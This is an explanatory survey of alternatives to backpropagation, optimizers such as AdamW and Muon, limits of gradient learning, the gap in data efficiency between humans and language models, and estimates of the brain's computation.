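Until recently, predictive coding worked only on small problems. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers, but on simple classification tasks. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) then trained a 10-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet images. Its top-5 error was 13.23%, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation. Predictive coding usually fixes the output at the correct answer, but they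 found that nudging the output slightly works much better on hard datasets.

This is much better than the 2018 results, but it doesn't beat backpropagation on equal compute. An ordinary chip has to simulate the settling in repeated rounds, each of which multiplies by the weights in both directions. The method therefore takes at least as much arithmetic as backpropagation, and its results are slightly worse. It is most promising for analog hardware, in which a physical system such as a network of resistors would settle by itself and might use far less energy. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether predictive coding networks could run efficiently on such hardware.

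### Forward-forward

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses real data, such as an image of a 7 with the label 7, and the other uses false data, such as the same image with the label 3. Each layer changes its own weights to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data, so the algorithm doesn't have to send errors back from later layers.

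*Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) reports that forward-forward matched backpropagation's accuracy on two datasets of small greyscale images, but took 4 to 13 times as long to train and used 3 to 10 times as much energy. Mono-Forward, a later method, also trains each layer with locally computed signals. In about 1,000 training runs, *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) found that, for the same number of passes through the data, Mono-Forward used 12.5% to 19.9% less energy than backpropagation on the largest networks tested, and about a quarter less memory. But it learns more slowly per pass, which has so far prevented an overall saving.

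### Random changes to every weight

An evolution strategy adds random noise to all the weights at once and measures how well the altered network does. After repeating this with different noise samples, it moves the weights towards the samples that scored well. It needs only forward passes and a final score, so it doesn't have to store values for a backward pass, and the network can contain operations that can't be differentiated.

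Suppose the true gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Raising both weights slightly gives a slope of 3 + 1 = 4. This slope combines the effects of both weights, so the method assigns 4 to each and estimates (4, 4). Raising the first weight and lowering the second gives a slope of 3 − 1 = 2 and an estimate of (2, −2). Each estimate is far off, but their average is the true gradient, (3, 1).

In a network with d weights, the estimate of each weight's derivative also includes the derivatives of the other d − 1 weights, with random signs. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) shows that averaging over n random directions gives an expected squared error of (d − 1)/n times the squared length of the gradient. A network with 124 million parameters therefore needs about 124 million directions to reduce the error to the size of the gradient. With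 two forward passes per direction, that is over 80 million times as much computation as backpropagation. Using fewer directions generally doesn't avoid the problem, because noisier estimates require smaller steps and therefore more of them. Keeping the noise constant as a network grows requires compute per step proportional to the square of the number of parameters.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the method about a hundred times faster for large models. Their program, EGGROLL, builds each matrix of noise from two short lists of numbers, so the whole population can share most of the multiplication. With a population of 1,048,576, it trained a small recurrent language model from scratch to a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation on batches of the same size. But EGGROLL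 used about 180 times as many chip-hours, and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, which works poorly for transformers. Evolution strategies may therefore be a way to use more compute when data is scarce, but this result is not evidence that they reduce the compute needed for training.

Chaubard and colleagues reduced the noise by splitting a model into separate networks, each with its own text and its own loss. With 8.44 million parameters in total and 150 chip-hours, two such networks reached a loss of 1.76 nats per byte, compared with 2.00 to 2.11 for a single network and 2.21 for their copy of EGGROLL. Raising the number of random directions from 64 to 1,024 did not close the gap. These gains are over other random methods, whereas backpropagation could train a network 15 times as large in about five hours on one fully used chip.

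### Evolution strategies on large language models

Evolution strategies do much better at fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular task. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) changed all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. The models had to solve Countdown puzzles, which involve combining a few given numbers to make a given total. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning methods that use backpropagation to make high-scoring answers more likely.

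| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO, better of two versions | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

One reason for the difference from pretraining is that backpropagation has less of an advantage in reinforcement learning. It computes the exact gradient of the loss on each pretraining batch, but in reinforcement learning the score depends on the model's randomly sampled answers, so PPO and GRPO also have to estimate the gradient from samples.

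Large pretrained models also tolerate surprisingly large random changes. According to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), an evolution strategy moves a model 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful one. The noise formula gives about this ratio for 7 billion parameters and a population of 30, since √(7 × 10⁹/30) is roughly 15,000. The formula is therefore compatible with the success of small populations if most of the irrelevant movement does little harm. Larger models may even need smaller populations. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters got worse late in training with populations of 8 and 16, and needed at least 32 to keep improving. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did about as well with 16 as with 64.

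Whether evolution strategies beat backpropagation on equal compute is disputed. Sarkar and colleagues gave EGGROLL and GRPO the same chip and training time to teach Countdown to a recurrent model with 1.5 billion parameters. EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO 23%, partly because EGGROLL's lower memory use let it try 1,024 answers at once, compared with GRPO's 64. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) repeated the comparison of Qiu and colleagues on two smaller models and found GRPO ahead by up to 3 or 4 percentage points at comparable compute. The evolution strategy also made the models forget more of what they already knew, so the irrelevant movement isn't always harmless. Even if evolution strategies do win, it is at a stage that needs a model already trained with backpropagation.

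### From gradient descent to Adam and Muon

Most developers keep backpropagation and improve the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for every weight, which makes it slow on a loss such as ½(p² + 100q²). Adam, from 2014, gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average m of the weight's recent derivatives and a running average s of their squares, and the common version AdamW updates the weight by

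w ← w − η·m/(√s + ε) − ηλw.

Here η is the overall step size, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the last term slowly shrinks the weights. Dividing by √s removes the difference in scale, so Adam's first step moves p and q by the same distance.

But Adam doesn't account for how the weights in a matrix work together. Suppose the gradient of a two-by-two weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This gradient is the sum of two patterns. In the first, which has strength 3, all four weights move together. In the second, which has strength 1, the two diagonal weights move in the opposite direction to the other two. Adam's first step rescales every entry to 1, so both rows become (1, 1) and the weaker pattern disappears. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others published in 2024, sets the strength of both patterns to about 1, which gives rows of about (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network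 can then also learn from the weaker pattern.

Finding the patterns exactly would take too long, so Muon applies a short formula to the whole matrix five times. Its effect on each strength r is

r ← 3.4445r − 4.7750r³ + 2.0315r⁵.

Strengths of 0.1 and 1 come out as 0.71 and 0.70. Muon only needs them to be nearly equal, because the step size can correct the overall scale. Developers usually keep AdamW for the token tables and other parameters outside the inner matrices. The Chinese model Kimi K2 used a version of Muon, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the later models that adopted it.

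### How much Muon saves

Several papers claimed that new optimizers train twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many of these claims relied on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the step size in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW twice as fast. They tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately and measured how much data each needed to reach the same loss. The best, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with about 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon did no better than AdamW on a set of benchmarks, and the researchers predicted from a fitted curve that it would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion.

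If the trend continued, Muon's gain would shrink as models grew, whereas the transformer's gain increased with scale. But *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon needs 48% to 52% of AdamW's FLOP, and that the saving grows slightly with model size. Its comparison is less careful than that of Wen and colleagues because it carried settings over from AdamW to Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) provides stronger evidence from a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, trained on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches twice as large for most of the run, so it can still be ahead well above 1.2 billion parameters, at least with large batches. Larger batches let more chips work at the same time, so part of Muon's benefit may be faster training rather than less arithmetic.

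On small models, Muon's extra computation can cancel out its savings. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW in pairs of runs with the same starting weights. Muon did better in every comparison on equal data, but AdamW did better on training time for language, because Muon's update took over half of that time. Better software greatly reduces the extra computation, to under 10% in work cited by Wen and colleagues.

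Pretraining loss may also be the wrong measure of an optimizer. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon, and that this reversal happens at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found no such reversal in models with 1.2 billion parameters, even with eight times the usual amount of data. After fine-tuning with AdamW, the models pretrained with Muon scored higher than those pretrained with AdamW on four tests, including one of school mathematics problems (30.8% against 27.8%).

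It is unclear from the evidence whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. But even in the most favourable of these comparisons, the advantage is only about a factor of 2, which is useful to a company that spends heavily on training but small compared with the estimated gain from the transformer.

### Limits of learning from gradients

Some theorems limit how fast any method that uses only gradients can be. For a bowl-shaped loss, let κ be the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest, which is 100 for ½(p² + 100q²). The number of steps that gradient descent needs grows in proportion to κ. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, it grows only in proportion to √κ. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved that no method can improve on √κ for all such losses if it uses only gradients and there are more parameters than steps. The theorem doesn't rule out faster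 methods that use more information about the problem. Muon, for example, uses the fact that the weights form matrices. The theorem is also about bowl-shaped losses, and the loss of a neural network isn't a simple bowl.

Gradient descent has a more striking weakness on parity problems. The learner sees strings of d bits, each labelled with whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and must predict the labels of new strings. A network with one hidden layer can represent any such rule, but in the experiments of *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), gradient training got harder as d grew. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

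This is because the gradient contains almost no information about the subset. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. The gradient depends on the hidden rule only through the rule's correlation with functions that the network computes. For any one function, the squares of its correlations with all 2^d rules add up to at most a fixed total. With 30 bits there are about a billion rules, so a typical correlation is about 0.00003. Detecting it would take about a billion examples, roughly as many as there are rules.

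Another algorithm learns parity easily. Suppose there are three bits, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for each bit that belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. If 100 has the label "odd", then s₁ = 1. If 110 is "even", then s₁ + s₂ is even, so s₂ = 1. If 011 is "odd", then s₂ + s₃ is odd, so s₃ = 0. The rule is the exclusive-or of the first two bits. For 30 bits, the same method usually needs tens of thousands of operations and little more than 30 examples.

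This proves that a learner can be far more efficient than gradient descent on some problems, in both data and computation. However, the usual lower bounds for gradient methods show only that each method fails on some parity rule. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, went further and proved that for any fixed rule with enough bits, a standard kind of gradient descent fails to train a network with one hidden layer. But *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm can recover the rule from the gradients of individual examples, and conjectures that gradient descent could learn parity from carefully designed starting weights. The difficulty has been proved only for ordinary networks and for gradients that are averaged or noisy.

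Changing the training data can also remove the difficulty. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) breaks the problem into steps that each combine two bits. With 30 bits there are only 435 possible pairs at first, so the correct one is easy to identify. A transformer trained on the intermediate results can then learn the whole rule.

Language differs from parity in ways that favour gradient descent. A learner that has found all but one of the bits in a parity rule still does no better than chance, so it has no partial success to build on. A language model can first learn which words are common, then which words tend to follow one another, and each discovery lowers the loss. Some language skills, such as long calculations without written steps, may be more like parity. The fast parity algorithm also depends on knowing in advance that the labels obey exact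 equations. It fails if even a small fraction of the labels are wrong, and no known algorithm then learns long parity rules quickly. Text is full of exceptions and unpredictable choices, and nobody knows of a structure in it that a different learner could exploit so completely, though no theorem rules one out.

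## How much data models need compared with people

A child learns to talk, read and reason from a few hundred million words at most, while developers train leading language models on tens of trillions of tokens. Researchers disagree about whether this gap is evidence that a much better algorithm is possible, and about whether such an algorithm would also need less computation.

### Tokens in a childhood

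The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out the case for a large gap in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He assumes that a person takes in an average of 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words,

or roughly his figure of 200 million tokens. He puts the training sets of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A set of 20 trillion is 100,000 times what a person gets, and one of 200 trillion is a million times as much.

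John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, makes a similar estimate in *Headroom for AI development*. Reading at 300 words a minute gives about 6.5 tokens a second, and listening to speech about half that. Allowing for sleep and silence, he estimates an average of one token a second, or 570 million tokens by the age of 18 and a billion by 31. He compares this with GPT-4, which by outside guesses needed roughly 10,000 times as many. Choosing better text does not seem to close the gap. Microsoft designed its small Phi models around carefully selected text, but still trained the latest one Langford considers on 10 trillion tokens.

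People and models end up with different skills, which weakens the comparison. Language models predict the next token better than people do, and they know facts from far more fields than anyone could study. Models need some of their trillions of training tokens to acquire that breadth. A fairer figure would be the amount of text a model needs to match one adult's knowledge, but nobody has measured it.

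Patel's other examples are less open to this objection. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier life count as training data. A rough calculation supports him in Tesla's case. Its customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the waking life of a 16-year-old, though Tesla may not have trained on all of it. People can also learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, whereas millions of hours of demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

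### Evolution and the size of the genome

People often object that a count starting at birth leaves out most of the data, because evolution has already trained the brain. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold the result of that training. It is even smaller than the 3 gigabytes he gives. *Headroom for AI development* counts 3.1 billion base pairs, which take up about 0.8 gigabytes at 2 bits each. Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up over 6,000 times as much space as the genome.

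Langford also estimates how much DNA could be specific to language. Humans and chimpanzees differ by about 35 million base pairs and separated roughly 10 million years ago. If language appeared a million years ago and both lines changed at a steady rate, a tenth of the difference arose since then, and half of that is on the human side. This leaves 1.75 million base pairs, or 3.5 million bits, which is less than half a megabyte. Counting all the DNA related to the brain raises the figure to about 2 billion bits, still roughly 100 times smaller than a large language model.

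These figures make it very unlikely that people are born with anything like a trained model's parameters. But a little built-in structure can greatly reduce how much has to be learned. Convolution takes a few lines of code to describe, yet it saved AlexNet billions of weights. Parity becomes easy to learn when the learner knows in advance that the labels obey exact equations.

Patel accepts this. He thinks evolution probably found good settings and loss functions for the brain, while learning happens within a lifetime. If so, evolution supplied a better, compact learning algorithm. This supports the claim that such an algorithm exists, but it may still be hard to find, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years and used whole lifetimes as trials.

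Patel adds that evolution can't explain why models still need so much data after pretraining. AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language with far less help. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice. Patel cites no measurements for this comparison, and there are counterexamples. A large language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after a single example in its prompt, though it doesn't retain what it learned once the example is gone.

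### Sight and the other senses

Children also see, hear and touch things, and most of what a word means to them comes from that experience. The optic nerves carry about 12 million bits of information per second, after allowing for the overlap between the two eyes. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds and has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits this way. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the model.

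Patel uses a lower estimate for sensory data, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, and doubts that this data matters much. Blind people and deaf people lack skills tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, which is enough for general intelligence. Steven Byrnes makes the same point about people who are both deaf and blind. He recalls, without having checked the figures, that sight supplies over 99% of the data going to the brain, and sight and hearing together over 99.5%. He also notes that frontier models train on images, which a fair comparison should count.

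This is good evidence that the volume of visual data is not what makes people intelligent, but it doesn't show that language alone would be enough. If Byrnes's figures are right, the remaining 0.5% is still about 10¹³ bits by the age of 12, over 10,000 times the information in 200 million tokens. A deafblind child can learn from touch and movement what objects are and what happens when they are dropped. No text-only model learns from touch or movement, and researchers can't raise a child without them to measure the difference they make.

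*Headroom for AI development* multiplies its estimate of a person's data by 1,000 to account for the senses, on the principle that a picture is worth a thousand words. That gives a trillion tokens by age 31, which is still about a tenth of what GPT-4 may have needed.

### Experienced people and untrained networks

Many striking comparisons are between an adult, who already knows a great deal, and a network that starts from random weights. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people by hiding the clues they normally use in a simple platform game. Some versions replaced objects such as keys and monsters with plain blocks. Others disguised the ladders and platforms, or turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled sideways. When the main visual clues were all hidden at once, the time people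 needed to finish the game rose from about 2 minutes to over 20. Many players explored almost at random and memorised what worked. A learning program tested on a smaller version of the game was largely unaffected by losing these clues, most of which it had never used.

Prior knowledge therefore accounts for a factor of at least 10 in this game, and the players still had some of it, such as expecting objects to stay where they are. It could explain much of the gap in driving and video games. But it can't explain the gap in language in the same way, because Patel counts words from birth.

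Byrnes argues that people need less practice than AI to learn to drive, even when both have the same amount of prior experience. He thinks no existing general learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. He reasons that if one could, a company would have used it, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

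One possible reason carmakers need so much data is that the finished network has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters of 4 bits each, whereas the brain has some 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. But memory is much less of a constraint in a data centre, so this doesn't explain why nobody has demonstrated a network there that learns to drive from as little data as a person does.

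### How much data a larger model could save

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss. If one synapse corresponds to one parameter, which is a very rough assumption, the brain is at least 20 times the size of a model with 5 trillion parameters. Could size alone explain why people need so little data?

The scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β gives an upper limit on the saving. When a developer has divided training compute optimally between parameters and tokens, shifting a little from one to the other leaves the loss unchanged. With C = 6ND, this requires

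αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

so the loss due to limited size is β/α times the loss due to limited data. Together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no loss due to size, so it can reach the same total with a smaller amount of data, D′:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, and so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The last column of the table gives this ratio for three sets of constants, all fitted to the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues. The third set comes from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026).

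| Source of the constants | α | β | Largest possible saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2 times |

Patel rounds the limit to about 10, and the corrections to the constants only lower it. Making a model 20 times larger, rather than infinitely large, would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 4. He concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

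His calculation starts from a model with the best balance of size and data, but many developers train on far more text than that balance requires. Their models are small for their training data, so enlarging them saves more data. With the second set of constants, an infinitely large model could in principle match one trained on 100 times the optimal number of tokens for its size, using about 180 times less data. That would reduce a training set of 40 trillion tokens to 220 billion, which is still over 1,000 times what a person gets. The choice to train small models therefore explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

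The result depends on the formula's assumption that the loss due to limited data stays at B/D^β however large the model is. If larger models could learn more from each token, that term would shrink as models grew and the limit would no longer hold.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this assumption. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million different tokens, with as many passes as helped. The formula implies that extra text should lower the loss by the same amount at every size. In fact it helped large models more, so the formula is wrong for this kind of training. Xu and colleagues fitted a new one in which size and data interact. For an infinitely large model, its loss is

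L = 0.306 + 2.249·U^-0.125

where U is the number of different tokens in billions. That gives 3.06 for 200 million tokens and 2.83 for 400 million, so the amount of text still limits even an infinitely large model.

This doesn't support the idea that size alone closes the gap. But the brain is about 100,000 times larger than the largest model in these experiments, and both formulas describe transformers trained with gradient descent, so they can't predict what a different algorithm would learn with 100 trillion connections.

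### Whether less data would mean more computation

Opponents of Patel's view argue that several ordinary causes together explain most of the gap, including prior knowledge, the senses and the brain's size. They add that AI companies had less incentive to make models learn more from each page, because text was plentiful and adding more of it usually cost less. They also think the brain gets extra practice by imagining the results of its actions, which current language models do little of during training.

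EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, shows how much imagined practice can help. It learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses those predictions to plan its moves. After the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its mean score was 2.43 times the human baseline and its median score was 1.29 times the baseline. But it beat the baseline on only 15 of the games. On Private Eye, which requires long exploration before any reward, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000.

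Programs like this do much more computation for each real example, because they have to generate the imagined ones and learn from them. If the brain works in a similar way, it could still need a lot of computation to learn from little data. A machine that learned from as little data as a person might need more training compute than today's models.

Byrnes argues that imagined practice should count when comparing how much data models and people need. The program AlphaZero mastered board games by playing 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, he would still consider 40 million the important number, because people don't imagine that many games either. Someone replaying yesterday's events has mostly stopped paying attention to the present, so replay takes the place of new experience.

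He grants that it is consistent to think of the brain as a language model with 100 trillion parameters, but he rejects the idea because brains differ from such models in so many ways. For example, people keep learning throughout their lives, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like transformer layers. He says he expects AI to need little computation mainly because of his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and less because of sample efficiency.

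Byrnes's reply weakens the claim that game-playing programs have already matched people, but it doesn't show that an algorithm as sample-efficient as the brain would use little computation. So far, researchers have mostly reduced the amount of data needed by using more computation.

### Learning from a fixed amount of text

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest since 2023, tests how much a model can learn from the number of words a child might hear. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which allow up to 10 million and 100 million words and test mostly grammar. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may go through the text ten times, and the rules don't limit FLOP. The model that won the language tasks in the 10-million-word track in 2025 learned by filling in hidden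 words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced an edition that covers several languages.

A good score in this contest shows that a model can learn grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but not that it could acquire an adult's knowledge and judgement that way. One extra track lets a small model learn by interacting with a larger one, so it benefits indirectly from the larger model's training text, which the word limit doesn't count.

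The simplest way to get more from a limited text is to train on it repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 in which about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, worthwhile gains continued to about 16 and further passes stopped helping at 40. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the formula that came out of that work. In it, the value of each further pass decays exponentially, so that U different tokens with R extra passes are worth

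U × (1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

fresh tokens, where R* is a constant that the fit has to find. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the text, 16 passes 10.5 times and 40 passes 14.9 times. The total can never exceed 16 times.

Training for too many passes over the same data makes a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation. After enough passes, or with enough parameters, the loss on new text began to rise because the models were memorising. Much stronger weight decay, the part of the AdamW update that slowly shrinks the weights, fixed this. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one, and the loss then kept falling as the models grew.

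Kim and colleagues improved the results further with ensembles, training several models on the same text in different random orders and from different random starting weights, then averaging their predictions. One explanation is that each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns. The table shows how many times more text the ordinary method would need to match each approach.

| Method | Best result measured | Extrapolated to unlimited size |
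|---|---|---|
| One model, strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble, strong weight decay | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The abstract's figure of 5.17 is extrapolated from several fitted curves, including one that extends to an infinite number of models. The measured 3.75 came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Training them for 16 passes over the data, the number given by the researchers' rule for ensembles at this size, takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single model of the compute-optimal size for 200 million tokens would have 10 million parameters and take about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the ensemble uses about 10,000 times as much compute.

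A small model can keep much of the benefit. Kim and colleagues trained one model with 300 million parameters partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight such models, and it retained 83% of the ensemble's improvement. They also fitted curves relating loss to the amount of training data, up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24 whichever method they used. If that continues, these methods reduce the data needed by the same factor at every scale.

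They report a larger data saving, 17.5 times, when further training a finished model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion. However, the single model used settings from earlier work that were probably poor. In the runs on 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

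Xu and colleagues added a second loss for predicting the next token when random earlier tokens are hidden. This makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised passages, and they estimate that it helps as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also explained why diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, had seemed to need less data than ordinary ones in an earlier result. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. Most of the apparent advantage had therefore come from comparison with a badly tuned ordinary model, and many claims for new optimizers have relied on similarly poor comparisons.

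The NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest that began in 2026, reverses the rules of the speedrun by fixing the text at 100 million tokens, allowing unlimited computation and ranking entries by loss. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much text. Researchers have since raised that ratio to about 12.9 by training each model partly to imitate the one before it and learning how much weight to give each model's predictions.

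These results show that there are still some easy ways to save data, which developers had little reason to look for while text was plentiful. Kim and colleagues note that the supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, far more slowly than training compute. But a factor of 13 is just over one order of magnitude, and the gap between a person and a frontier model is about five orders of magnitude. Kim and colleagues' ensembles also approach a limit, so adding more models of the same kind would not close the rest of the gap.

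### Companies betting on the gap

A company can make money from a model that learns inefficiently, because it spreads the cost of training over billions of uses. Sample efficiency matters more where data is scarce, as in robotics or in adapting a model to one person. Two start-ups are looking for methods that need far less data.

The startup Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models, and is interested in new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent. Cahn, in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, says his firm, Sequoia, invested because it sees data efficiency as the bottleneck for further progress in AI. Neuronfeed's directory entry, *flapping airplanes*, puts the company's value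 at $1.5 billion and says it is keeping its research directions secret. The company does not appear to have published any results.

Core Automation has the more modest goal of building models that need 100 times less data and keep learning after release. Its founders are Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. The Decoder reported in January that Tworek was trying to raise $500 million to $1 billion.

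The founders explained their aims in an interview, which the Chinese technology site 机器之心 covered in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). After release, a model can currently learn either from its prompt, which holds a limited amount and is soon cleared, or from further training, which takes a lot of data and can damage what it learned earlier. Tworek wants to build the ability to learn into the design, so that a model could update itself from a few experiences without forgetting earlier ones. Anil adds that a new design must run efficiently on real hardware. They don't insist on abandoning the transformer.

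The interview describes what such a system should do but reports no experiment showing that one can do it. Tworek's earlier expectations are a reason for caution, because in 2024 he thought large-scale reinforcement learning might produce human-level AI by 2025. Data efficiency improved about 13-fold in the Slowrun, which used a very small text. This is roughly an eighth of the improvement Core Automation hopes to achieve.

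## How much computation learning needs: the brain and the theoretical limits

People learn language from far fewer words than models do, but the brain may do much more computation for each word. To compare the two, researchers have to express the brain's activity in FLOP, although neurons don't perform FLOP. Researchers can also look for the minimum computation that learning needs by using mathematical theorems that apply to any learner.

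### The brain's computation per second

Most later comparisons start from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods.

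The method he trusts most counts spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send to one another across synapses. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second through each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP to model one spike at one synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Product: FLOP per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

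One FLOP covers a simple model in which a synapse adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's total. The factor of 100 allows for more complicated effects. The same range would also cover computing whether each neuron fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate. Some learning processes are slow, so they may need less computation than the spikes do, but Carlsmith calls them a significant source of uncertainty.

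The true requirement could also lie outside the range. It could be higher if the exact timing of spikes matters. An estimate based on one very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron is 10²¹ FLOP per second for the whole brain. The requirement could be lower if many neurons are noisy or redundant, because a computer could then skip much of their activity. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower number stronger. Neuroscientists can't yet narrow the range much. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

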